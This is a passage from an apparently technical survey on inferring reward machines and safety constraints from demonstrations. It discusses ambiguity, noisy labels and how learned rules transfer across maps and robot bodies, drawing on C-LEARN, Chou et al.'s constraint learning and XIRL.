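Shehab and colleagues use a method for finding machine states that would normally leave out the carpet. Their learner is given the environment, the labels and the expert's probability of choosing each action after every possible sequence of events up to some length. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states.

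In the coffee corridor, the expert turns right at tile 3 before getting coffee and left afterwards. The learner therefore needs separate states for "no coffee yet" and "has coffee". Whether the robot has crossed a carpet doesn't affect what the expert does next, so the learner doesn't need a separate state for it.

A solver then searches for the machine with the fewest states that is consistent with all these differences. Standard IRL infers the rewards, which can depend only on the machine state and the next label.

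Shehab and colleagues prove that if the environment has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and the true machine has at most $n$, a machine learned from sequences of length $|\mathcal{S}|n^2$ produces the same behaviour as the true one after sequences of any length. In their first example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 tiles. With four machine states, the guarantee requires sequences of 256 events, but sequences of six were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which differed only in how their states were numbered.

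The guarantee applies only to the environment where the expert acted. Suppose the errand is still coffee, then the desk, but the only way to the printer is through the coffee room. The robot cannot reach the printer before getting coffee, so the expert's behaviour does not show what the machine should do if *printer* occurs in $u_0$. The machine could stay in $u_0$, move to $u_1$ or end, and all three versions fit the expert's behaviour on the source map perfectly.

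On a new floor with the printer beside the entrance, the second version treats visiting the printer as getting coffee, so the robot can go from the printer straight to the desk and collect its reward. Looking for the smallest machine doesn't prevent this, because all three versions have the same number of states. If a machine with $n$ states has $m$ transitions that can't occur on the source map, and nothing else restricts them, up to $n^m$ versions fit equally well, or 81 for three states and four such transitions.

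Shehab and colleagues came close to testing transfer when they added a hallway between the patrolled rooms. They manually added a hallway event that had no effect in any state to the true machine, then learned the machine again on the new map, using sequences of up to nine events. A machine carried over from the first map would have had no transition for the hallway, so someone would have had to add one.

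One of their block-stacking examples shows another kind of ambiguity. The robot has to stack blocks in two configurations without passing through a bad one. After success, it gets a reward of 1 at every step, and after the bad configuration it gets nothing more. In both cases, later actions don't affect the reward, so the expert acts at random. The learner found more than 1,000 machines with up to four states that fit this behaviour. When limited to three states, it still found one, apparently by combining success and failure into a single state.

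Combining the states doesn't necessarily cause problems in the original task, since the reward for entering the combined state can still depend on how the robot got there. But if someone added a third configuration to the task, the machine would have no record of whether the first two steps had succeeded.

### Too few demonstrations, too many states

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. With a limited number of recordings, an expert who turns left half the time might appear to do so 48% of the time after one sequence and 55% after another. A learner that required these estimates to match exactly would assign the two sequences to different states and build an unnecessarily large machine.

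One algorithm in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a reward machine that stores every recorded sequence as a separate branch of a tree. This machine reproduces every recorded sequence but gives no output for any other. The algorithm then generalises by merging states, and it undoes any merger that contradicts the recorded rewards.

Successful demonstrations without recorded rewards would provide no such contradictions, so the algorithm could keep merging states until only one was left, and that state would accept any behaviour. Shehab and colleagues avoid this by using differences in the expert's behaviour as evidence against merging.

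For their probabilistic automata, Baert and colleagues instead assume that two sequences lead to the same state if they complete the same set of steps, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed. For example, four blocks can be placed in 24 orders, but there are only 12 ways to go from one placed block to two, and another 12 to go from two to three. Each demonstration includes one transition of each kind, so 12 well-chosen demonstrations can cover every transition, and the automaton will then allow all 24 orders.

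With three blocks, the same calculation gives six demonstrations, the number Baert and colleagues used for their reward machine. If one of the six had been missing, the machine would have lacked a transition, such as placing the green block after the red one. A robot that had placed the red block and could find only the green one would then have been stuck.

The assumption also limits which tasks the automaton can represent. The algorithm records each step at most once per demonstration, so it can't learn that the robot has to visit the same place twice.

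Large machines are also harder to learn. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or events increases. Baert and colleagues found that a solver-based method timed out on tasks with more than three steps. *FORM* uses first-order logic, which can refer to all objects of a kind without naming each one. A conventional machine for an errand that visits desks 1, 2 and 3 has no event for a fourth desk. A first-order machine could refer to "every desk" instead, and so apply to both floors. *FORM* learns its machines from runs with known rewards, so it doesn't show that demonstrations alone are enough.

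### When the labels are wrong

A correct machine can still fail if the labels are wrong. Suppose a detector reports coffee by mistake on 1% of steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 18%. A false report moves the machine to $u_1$ for the rest of the run, so the robot can go straight to the desk and get the delivery reward without any coffee. The mistake lasts because the machine remembers past labels. If the reward depended only on the current label, the mistake would affect a single step.

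The opposite error is to miss an event that did happen. In Baert and colleagues' image-based experiments, the image comparison sometimes failed to recognise that the robot had put a block in the right place. The reward machine then didn't advance, and the robot could remain stuck until the episode ended. Both kinds of error may be more common in a new environment, where objects can look different.

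*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses noise. But methods that tolerate noisy labels still need a labelling function, as Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*.

Their own learner infers the labels and the reward machine together. It compares the expert's behaviour after different sequences of states, and a solver assigns a label to each state in the source environment. The learner can also request longer versions of particular trajectories to use data more efficiently.

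Learning the labels helps when nobody can supply them, but it makes transfer harder. The labelling function is a table with one entry for each state in the source, so it can't label states on a new map. The labels also have no names. If the table gives two tiles the label 3, a person has to work out that both have coffee makers before labelling the coffee makers on another floor.

### Does the labelling function do the transferring?

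One objection to reward machines is that they transfer mainly because of the labelling function. If a detector can find the coffee and the desk on every floor, a scalar reward based on the same detector should transfer too. The choice of measurements mattered just as much in the peg task, where the robot measured angles from the hole.

Camacho and colleagues' experiments give the objection some support. In one version of the stacking task, the simulator changed the blocks' colours whenever the gripper held a block. The learner with shaped rewards but no machine state then did as well as the one with the full machine. So in this task, the machine state seems to have helped mainly by providing information that was hard to extract from the image.

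But the labels alone aren't enough for a task with several steps, so a fair comparison would be with an IRL reward that depends on both the same labels and a memory state.

As in Littman and colleagues' example, one bit of memory, here recording whether the robot has coffee, would let this alternative transfer as well as the machine. The last stage of Shehab and colleagues' method is IRL of this kind, with the inferred machine supplying the memory. They also note that when the machine has only one state, the problem reduces to standard IRL.

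However, supplying that bit would give the learner much of the rule, as it would have for *ILCL*'s rivals. A more neutral baseline would record which kinds of event had occurred so far. With ten kinds of event, this memory has 1,024 possible states, and a reward for each combination of memory state and next event has 10,240 entries. A reward machine with three states has only 30 entries, so it could plausibly be learned from fewer demonstrations.

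The general memory can also fail when the carpet is removed. In every demonstration, the robot reaches the desk after both *carpet* and *coffee*. On a map without a carpet, it arrives after *coffee* alone, which the learner has never seen. The demonstrations don't determine the reward for this combination, and a learner that gives unseen combinations zero reward would make the task impossible, as the overfitted machine did. A search for the smallest machine might avoid this, which would be an advantage over the general memory.

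Neither Camacho and colleagues nor Baert and colleagues compared their machines with a learned reward of this kind, and in their four examples Shehab and colleagues compared the inferred machine only with the true one. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learned machines provided a more useful memory than the recurrent neural networks of rival methods in three environments where the agent couldn't see everything it needed. But those agents learned from their own experience and could observe their rewards, so the result doesn't settle which kind of memory transfers better when a learner has only demonstrations.

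## Specifications moved from one robot to another

Apart from the simulated Ant and Point, the experiments so far have mostly kept the robot's body the same. *C-LEARN* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2017) was an early attempt to move a learned specification between very different robots. It taught four tasks to Optimus, a wheeled robot with two arms, and then had Atlas, a two-legged humanoid, plan the same tasks without new demonstrations.

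### A cylinder, a door and a tray

C-LEARN describes a task as a sequence of keyframes, the few moments when the position of the robot's hand matters, and lists geometric constraints for each one. An operator demonstrates the task by steering the hand using a 3D interface and marking the keyframes. The system records where the hand is relative to the object.

In the first of two learning phases, the operator demonstrates each way of grasping an object, such as taking a cylinder from the side or from the top. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah used seven demonstrations for each grasp, with the object in a different place every time. A clustering algorithm groups matching keyframes, and the spread within each group determines which constraints apply.

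| Constraint | What it requires | When C-LEARN adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Task space region | The hand is within a range of positions and angles around a target | The demonstrations vary by more than a set threshold |
| Alignment | An axis of the hand is parallel or perpendicular to an axis of the object | The angle between them varies by less than a set threshold |
| Move in line | The hand moves in a straight line without turning | Alignment applies at two keyframes in a row |

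If the operator grasps a cylinder at many heights but always at a right angle, C-LEARN lets the height vary and fixes the angle. It can't determine whether the right angle was necessary or just a habit, and Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah acknowledge that the method can constrain a task too much or too little.

In the second phase, the operator demonstrates the whole task once. C-LEARN matches the reaching and grasping steps to the nearest entry in its knowledge base and stores each later keyframe relative to the one before it.

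To carry out the task, a planner looks for a sequence of joint angles $q_1,\dots,q_k$ that solves

$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_k}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}(q_{\text{nom},j}-q_j)^\top W\,(q_{\text{nom},j}-q_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(q_1,\dots,q_k)\le b_i .$$

The sum penalises departures from a reference posture $q_{\text{nom}}$, with weights $W$. The full version also penalises speed and acceleration. The learned constraints are among the conditions $f_i \le b_i$. To check whether the hand is perpendicular to the cylinder, the planner calculates the hand's orientation from the joint angles using a model of the robot's kinematics, so this step changes with the robot. For Atlas, Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah kept the keyframes and the learned constraints, replaced the kinematic model, and added a balance constraint that keeps the centre of mass above the feet.

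| Task | Optimus alone | Optimus with an operator | Atlas in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a cylinder into a container | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10, one adjustment | 10 of 10 |
| Hold a box and pull a cylinder out of it | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10, three adjustments | 10 of 10 |
| Open a door and push a button inside | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10, two adjustments | 10 of 10 |
| Lift a tray with both hands | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10, none | 10 of 10 |

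Optimus was a real robot, and its five failures happened because its arms didn't follow the planned motion accurately enough. Atlas was tested in kinematic simulations, which calculate positions but not forces, so it couldn't fail this way. Its perfect score therefore doesn't mean the tasks suited it better. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah say the plans would also have been stable on the real Atlas, but they didn't run them on it.

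The Atlas simulations showed which constraints the transfer depended on. Without the alignment constraints, the hands approached the cylinder at looser angles. The plans failed to complete the task when the straight-line constraint was removed, and also when the only constraints left were the task space regions, which roughly record where the hand had been.

Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah didn't compare C-LEARN with a learned reward or any other method. They also limited the Optimus trials to object positions the robot could reach, and the planner didn't check for collisions.

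### Proving that a state is unsafe

C-LEARN infers constraints from what the demonstrations have in common. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) instead infers them from routes the demonstrator did not take, much as Scobee and Sastry later did. Its learner is given the demonstrator's dynamics and cost function, such as path length, and assumes that any lower-cost route that obeys the known constraints must break an unknown one.

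In the small office with nine tiles, the demonstrator used every tile on the shortcut except the wet one, so the wet tile must be forbidden. If the shortcut had crossed two unvisited tiles, the learner would have known only that at least one of them was forbidden.

To check a tile, the learner assumes it is safe and uses a solver to check whether any set of forbidden tiles still explains the data. If none does, the tile is proved unsafe. A 5 × 5 grid has about 33.6 million possible sets of forbidden tiles. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the tiles the demonstrator had used, and the more efficient routes reduced these to three. No further demonstration could have distinguished between the three, because no errand had a more efficient route through just one of the two tiles still in doubt.

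Chou and colleagues prove that every state the learner marks as proved unsafe is unsafe. The learner marks a state this way only if it is unsafe in every set of forbidden states that could explain the data, and the true set is always one of these. The proof requires that the demonstrator's cost be optimal or within a known factor of optimal, that no grid cell contain both safe and unsafe states, and that each route have enough recorded points.

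This guarantee is useful for transfer because the proved set can't contain the demonstrator's dynamics, which are hidden in other learned constraints. For example, a state stays undecided if it isn't a crash but the demonstrator's car would inevitably have crashed from there.

However, the set of states proved unsafe can be small. To prove that a state is unsafe, the learner needs a more efficient route on which every other state is known to be safe, so the unsafe state has to be within one step of a safe one. If an obstacle is 10 m wide and the vehicle moves at most 1 m per step, only the obstacle's outer metre can be proved unsafe. A faster robot that moves 2 m per step could plan a path that jumps over that metre and lands inside the obstacle. Keeping the new robot within states proved safe would be safer, but this again excludes the undecided states that a more agile robot could use.

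*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) avoids the one-step limit by assuming a shape for the constraint. If the forbidden region is a box and the learner has proved that two opposite corners are unsafe, everything between them is unsafe too. This inference is sound only if the true shape is among the candidates. For constraints that boxes fit poorly, *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a more flexible statistical model and plans paths that are safe with a chosen probability.

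The third step was to require the learner to know less about the demonstrator. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, assume only that no small change to the demonstrated path would have lowered its cost without violating a constraint. If the path bends where a straighter one would have been shorter, it must be touching the edge of a constraint there. The learner can also search over several possible cost functions, but this works only if their effects are similar enough. In one example, a family of costs with two weights included a preference for long paths. The learner could prove nothing, because that preference could explain a detour without any obstacle. It recovered the obstacle exactly when given a family with 20 weights, all of which penalised length.

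These papers are not evidence of transfer between robots, though they are easy to misread that way. In the 2018 abstract, "generalizes across system dynamics" means that the researchers ran the method separately on each system, with new demonstrations.

| Test | Unknown rule | What changed after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple vehicle models (2018) | Stay out of certain areas | Nothing; the learner started again for each vehicle |
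| Seven-joint arm (2019) | Keep the hand within a range of positions and angles | Nothing |
| Quadrotor (2019) | Keep its rate of rotation within limits | Nothing |
| Bartending arm (2020) | Don't spill, hit the furniture or crowd the customer | New paths for the arm, at the same bar |

In the tests where nothing changed, Chou and colleagues compared the learned constraint with the true one. For the quadrotor, two demonstrations were enough for an exact match. The bartending test changed the task. The arm learned 15 limits from five human demonstrations in virtual reality, then planned new paths that obeyed them. The demonstrations weren't optimal, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply, but Chou and colleagues found that the proved sets were usually still conservative.

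Two further papers by Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) tested related methods on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* describes a method that keeps a range of possible constraints and narrows it using what the robot observes while moving. This could help a new robot, which may have to enter states that the demonstrations left undecided. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* describes a method that learns the order of a task's stages as a formula, along with the regions the formula refers to.

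### A reward that works for an unseen body

Learned rewards can also work for an agent with a new body. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learned a reward from videos of several differently shaped agents doing the same task. The videos did not record the agents' actions, which would have been of little use for a different body.

The task was a two-dimensional version of sweeping, in which each of four agents had to push three pieces of debris into a zone. Three were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a round gripper with two arms. The longest stick could sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper often had to fetch the pieces one by one and took more than twice as long.

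XIRL first trains a neural network $\phi$ that turns each image into 32 numbers. During training, it takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar moment in another video, and then finds the moment in the first video most similar to that one. The loss is the squared distance, in frames, between the starting and ending points in the first video. For example, if it goes from frame 20 of the long stick's video to frame 46 of the gripper's and back to frame 23, the loss is $3^2 = 9$. To keep this loss low, the network has to give similar numbers to frames that show the same stage of the task, whichever agent is in them, so nobody has to match the frames by hand.

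The reward for a state $s$ is then

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\big\lVert \phi(s) - g\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the average of $\phi$ over the last frames of all the demonstrations, and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. The reward therefore rises as the scene comes to look more like a finished task.

To test transfer, Zakka and colleagues left out one agent at a time, trained the network on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, and froze it. The fourth agent then learned a policy by trial and error, using only the reward from the frozen network. Over five random seeds, the new agents learned significantly better with XIRL's reward than with three other learned rewards. In some cases they needed less practice than with the true reward, which the environment gave only at the end of each attempt. The paper reports these results as learning curves.

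The four tests varied in difficulty. When Zakka and colleagues left out the medium stick, the network had already trained on both a longer and a shorter one. Leaving out the gripper was a harder test because no other agent could grasp.

Zakka and colleagues also trained the network on videos of people pushing an object and used the reward to teach a simulated robot arm. The arm learned with less practice than it did with the environment's reward alone or with RLV, an earlier method that needs people to match some of the frames. But the RLV results came from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm, and this may explain part of the difference. They didn't train a real robot.

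These results are strong evidence that scalar rewards need not be tied to the demonstrator's body. XIRL's reward depends only on what the scene looks like, so it resembles the state-only rewards that transferred in Fu and colleagues' experiments. But it transfers only one task, and sweeping the debris somewhere else would require new videos. It also isn't designed to enforce a rule during the task. In a drawer-opening task, an arm that hit the drawer instead of opening it still got a partial reward for moving towards it. That reward helps early in training, but it is wrong for a robot that must never hit the drawer.

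C-LEARN needs a model of the new robot and the positions of the objects, which Optimus got from printed markers. The new robot can then plan without practice. XIRL needs no model of the new robot, but it used 3,000 demonstrations, and the new agent had to practise. Neither paper compares a learned constraint with a learned reward.

### From a person's hand to a robot's

The largest change of body in common use is from a person to a robot. In *Learning Constrained Generalizable Policies by Demonstration*, Armesto, Ivan and colleagues (2017) learned a wiping motion from human demonstrations on flat surfaces, and a robot reproduced it on an unknown curved surface. The robot used force and torque measurements to keep the tool aligned with the surface, so the learned motion didn't have to contain the new surface's shape.

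*Teaching contact-rich tasks from visual demonstrations by constraint extraction* (2023) divides the movements in visual recordings of a task into phases with different kinds of contact, then fits a geometric constraint to each phase. A real robot used these constraints to plan its movements in cabling and rake tasks, and used its own force sensor to detect when contact began.

Both methods take geometry from the demonstration and rely on the robot's own sensors for force, which makes sense because a video shows force only indirectly. Li points out that the geometry can also be ambiguous, because a single path may fit several kinds of constraint. For example, if a door's handle is 80 cm from the hinge and the door opens by 10°, the handle's path departs from a straight line by only 3 mm, so on camera the motion might be indistinguishable from that of a sliding drawer. Li adds that demonstrations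 may contain less information about contact as people become familiar with a task. Li's robot therefore makes exploratory movements, choosing those that best distinguish between the remaining possible constraints.

Some recent systems use similar geometric constraints without learning them from demonstrations. *ReKep* (2024) uses a vision-language model to derive them from a written instruction and images with depth measurements. It divides a task into stages and tracks a few points on the objects. Each stage has sub-goal constraints, which must hold at its end, and path constraints, which must hold throughout. For pouring tea, a path constraint could keep the pot upright on the way to the cup.

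A robot's success with *ReKep* is evidence that constraints on points are a practical way to instruct a robot, but not that a constraint learned from one body works on another, because a vision-language model writes *ReKep*'s constraints without demonstrations. The likely errors also differ. A method that learns from demonstrations may treat the demonstrator's habits or physical limits as rules. A vision-language model avoids that error but may set a wrong limit, with no demonstration to check it against. Qiu and colleagues' method belongs with the learned constraints because it learns its limits on tracked points from video demonstrations, even though its rules look much like *ReKep*'s. *Video2STL* falls in between, since a model writes the form of each rule and the numbers come from successful robot runs.

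### Rules about objects and rules about the body

Most of the rules that moved easily were about objects or places, such as a hand being at right angles to a cylinder or debris being inside a zone. Such a rule keeps its meaning when the robot changes because the object or place hasn't changed. The new robot only needs a way to measure the same relation and achieve it with its own joints.

Rules about joints don't have this property. Suppose an arm has two 50 cm segments and has to keep its hand at least 71 cm from its shoulder to avoid hitting its own base. A learner that sees only the joint angles could express this as keeping the elbow open by at least 90°. On an arm with two 80 cm segments, the same elbow angle puts the hand 113 cm from the shoulder, so the rule would keep the longer arm out of more than 40 cm of usable space. An arm with three segments has no single elbow for the rule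 to refer to. If the learner had used the distance between hand and shoulder, the rule would have applied to all three arms, though 71 cm might not be the right distance for another base.

Forces and speeds are harder to transfer because the same value can have different effects on two robots. A force of 10 N is gentle through a 100 cm² sponge, but through a 1 cm² fingertip it produces 100 times the pressure. At 0.5 m/s, a 10 kg robot has 1.25 J of kinetic energy and an 80 kg robot has 10 J. The heavier robot would have to slow to about 0.18 m/s to keep the energy of a collision the same. Braking distances may differ too, as they did for the agile and sluggish cars.

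The limit on the quadrotor's rotation is a rule of this kind. The learner recovered it exactly, but the number would help a larger quadrotor only if the reason for the limit still applied. A limit that prevented camera blur might well carry over if the larger quadrotor used the same camera, but one that reflected what the motors could handle would have to be learned again.

Rules defined relative to objects can also fail on a new robot. C-LEARN records the pose of a hand relative to an object, and a good pose for a three-fingered gripper may not suit a suction cup. The new robot may also be unable to reach the required pose, or may reach it only by swinging its elbow into something, which a rule about the hand doesn't prevent.

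For the bartending arm, Chou and colleagues accounted for the elbow by defining the space around the customer as a box in the room and checking 18 points along the arm against it. The box doesn't depend on the arm, so a user who wanted to move the rule to another arm could keep the box, choose new points and use the new arm's kinematics to work out where they are. If the learner had instead stored the forbidden combinations of the seven joint angles, the user could not have reused any of them on the new arm.
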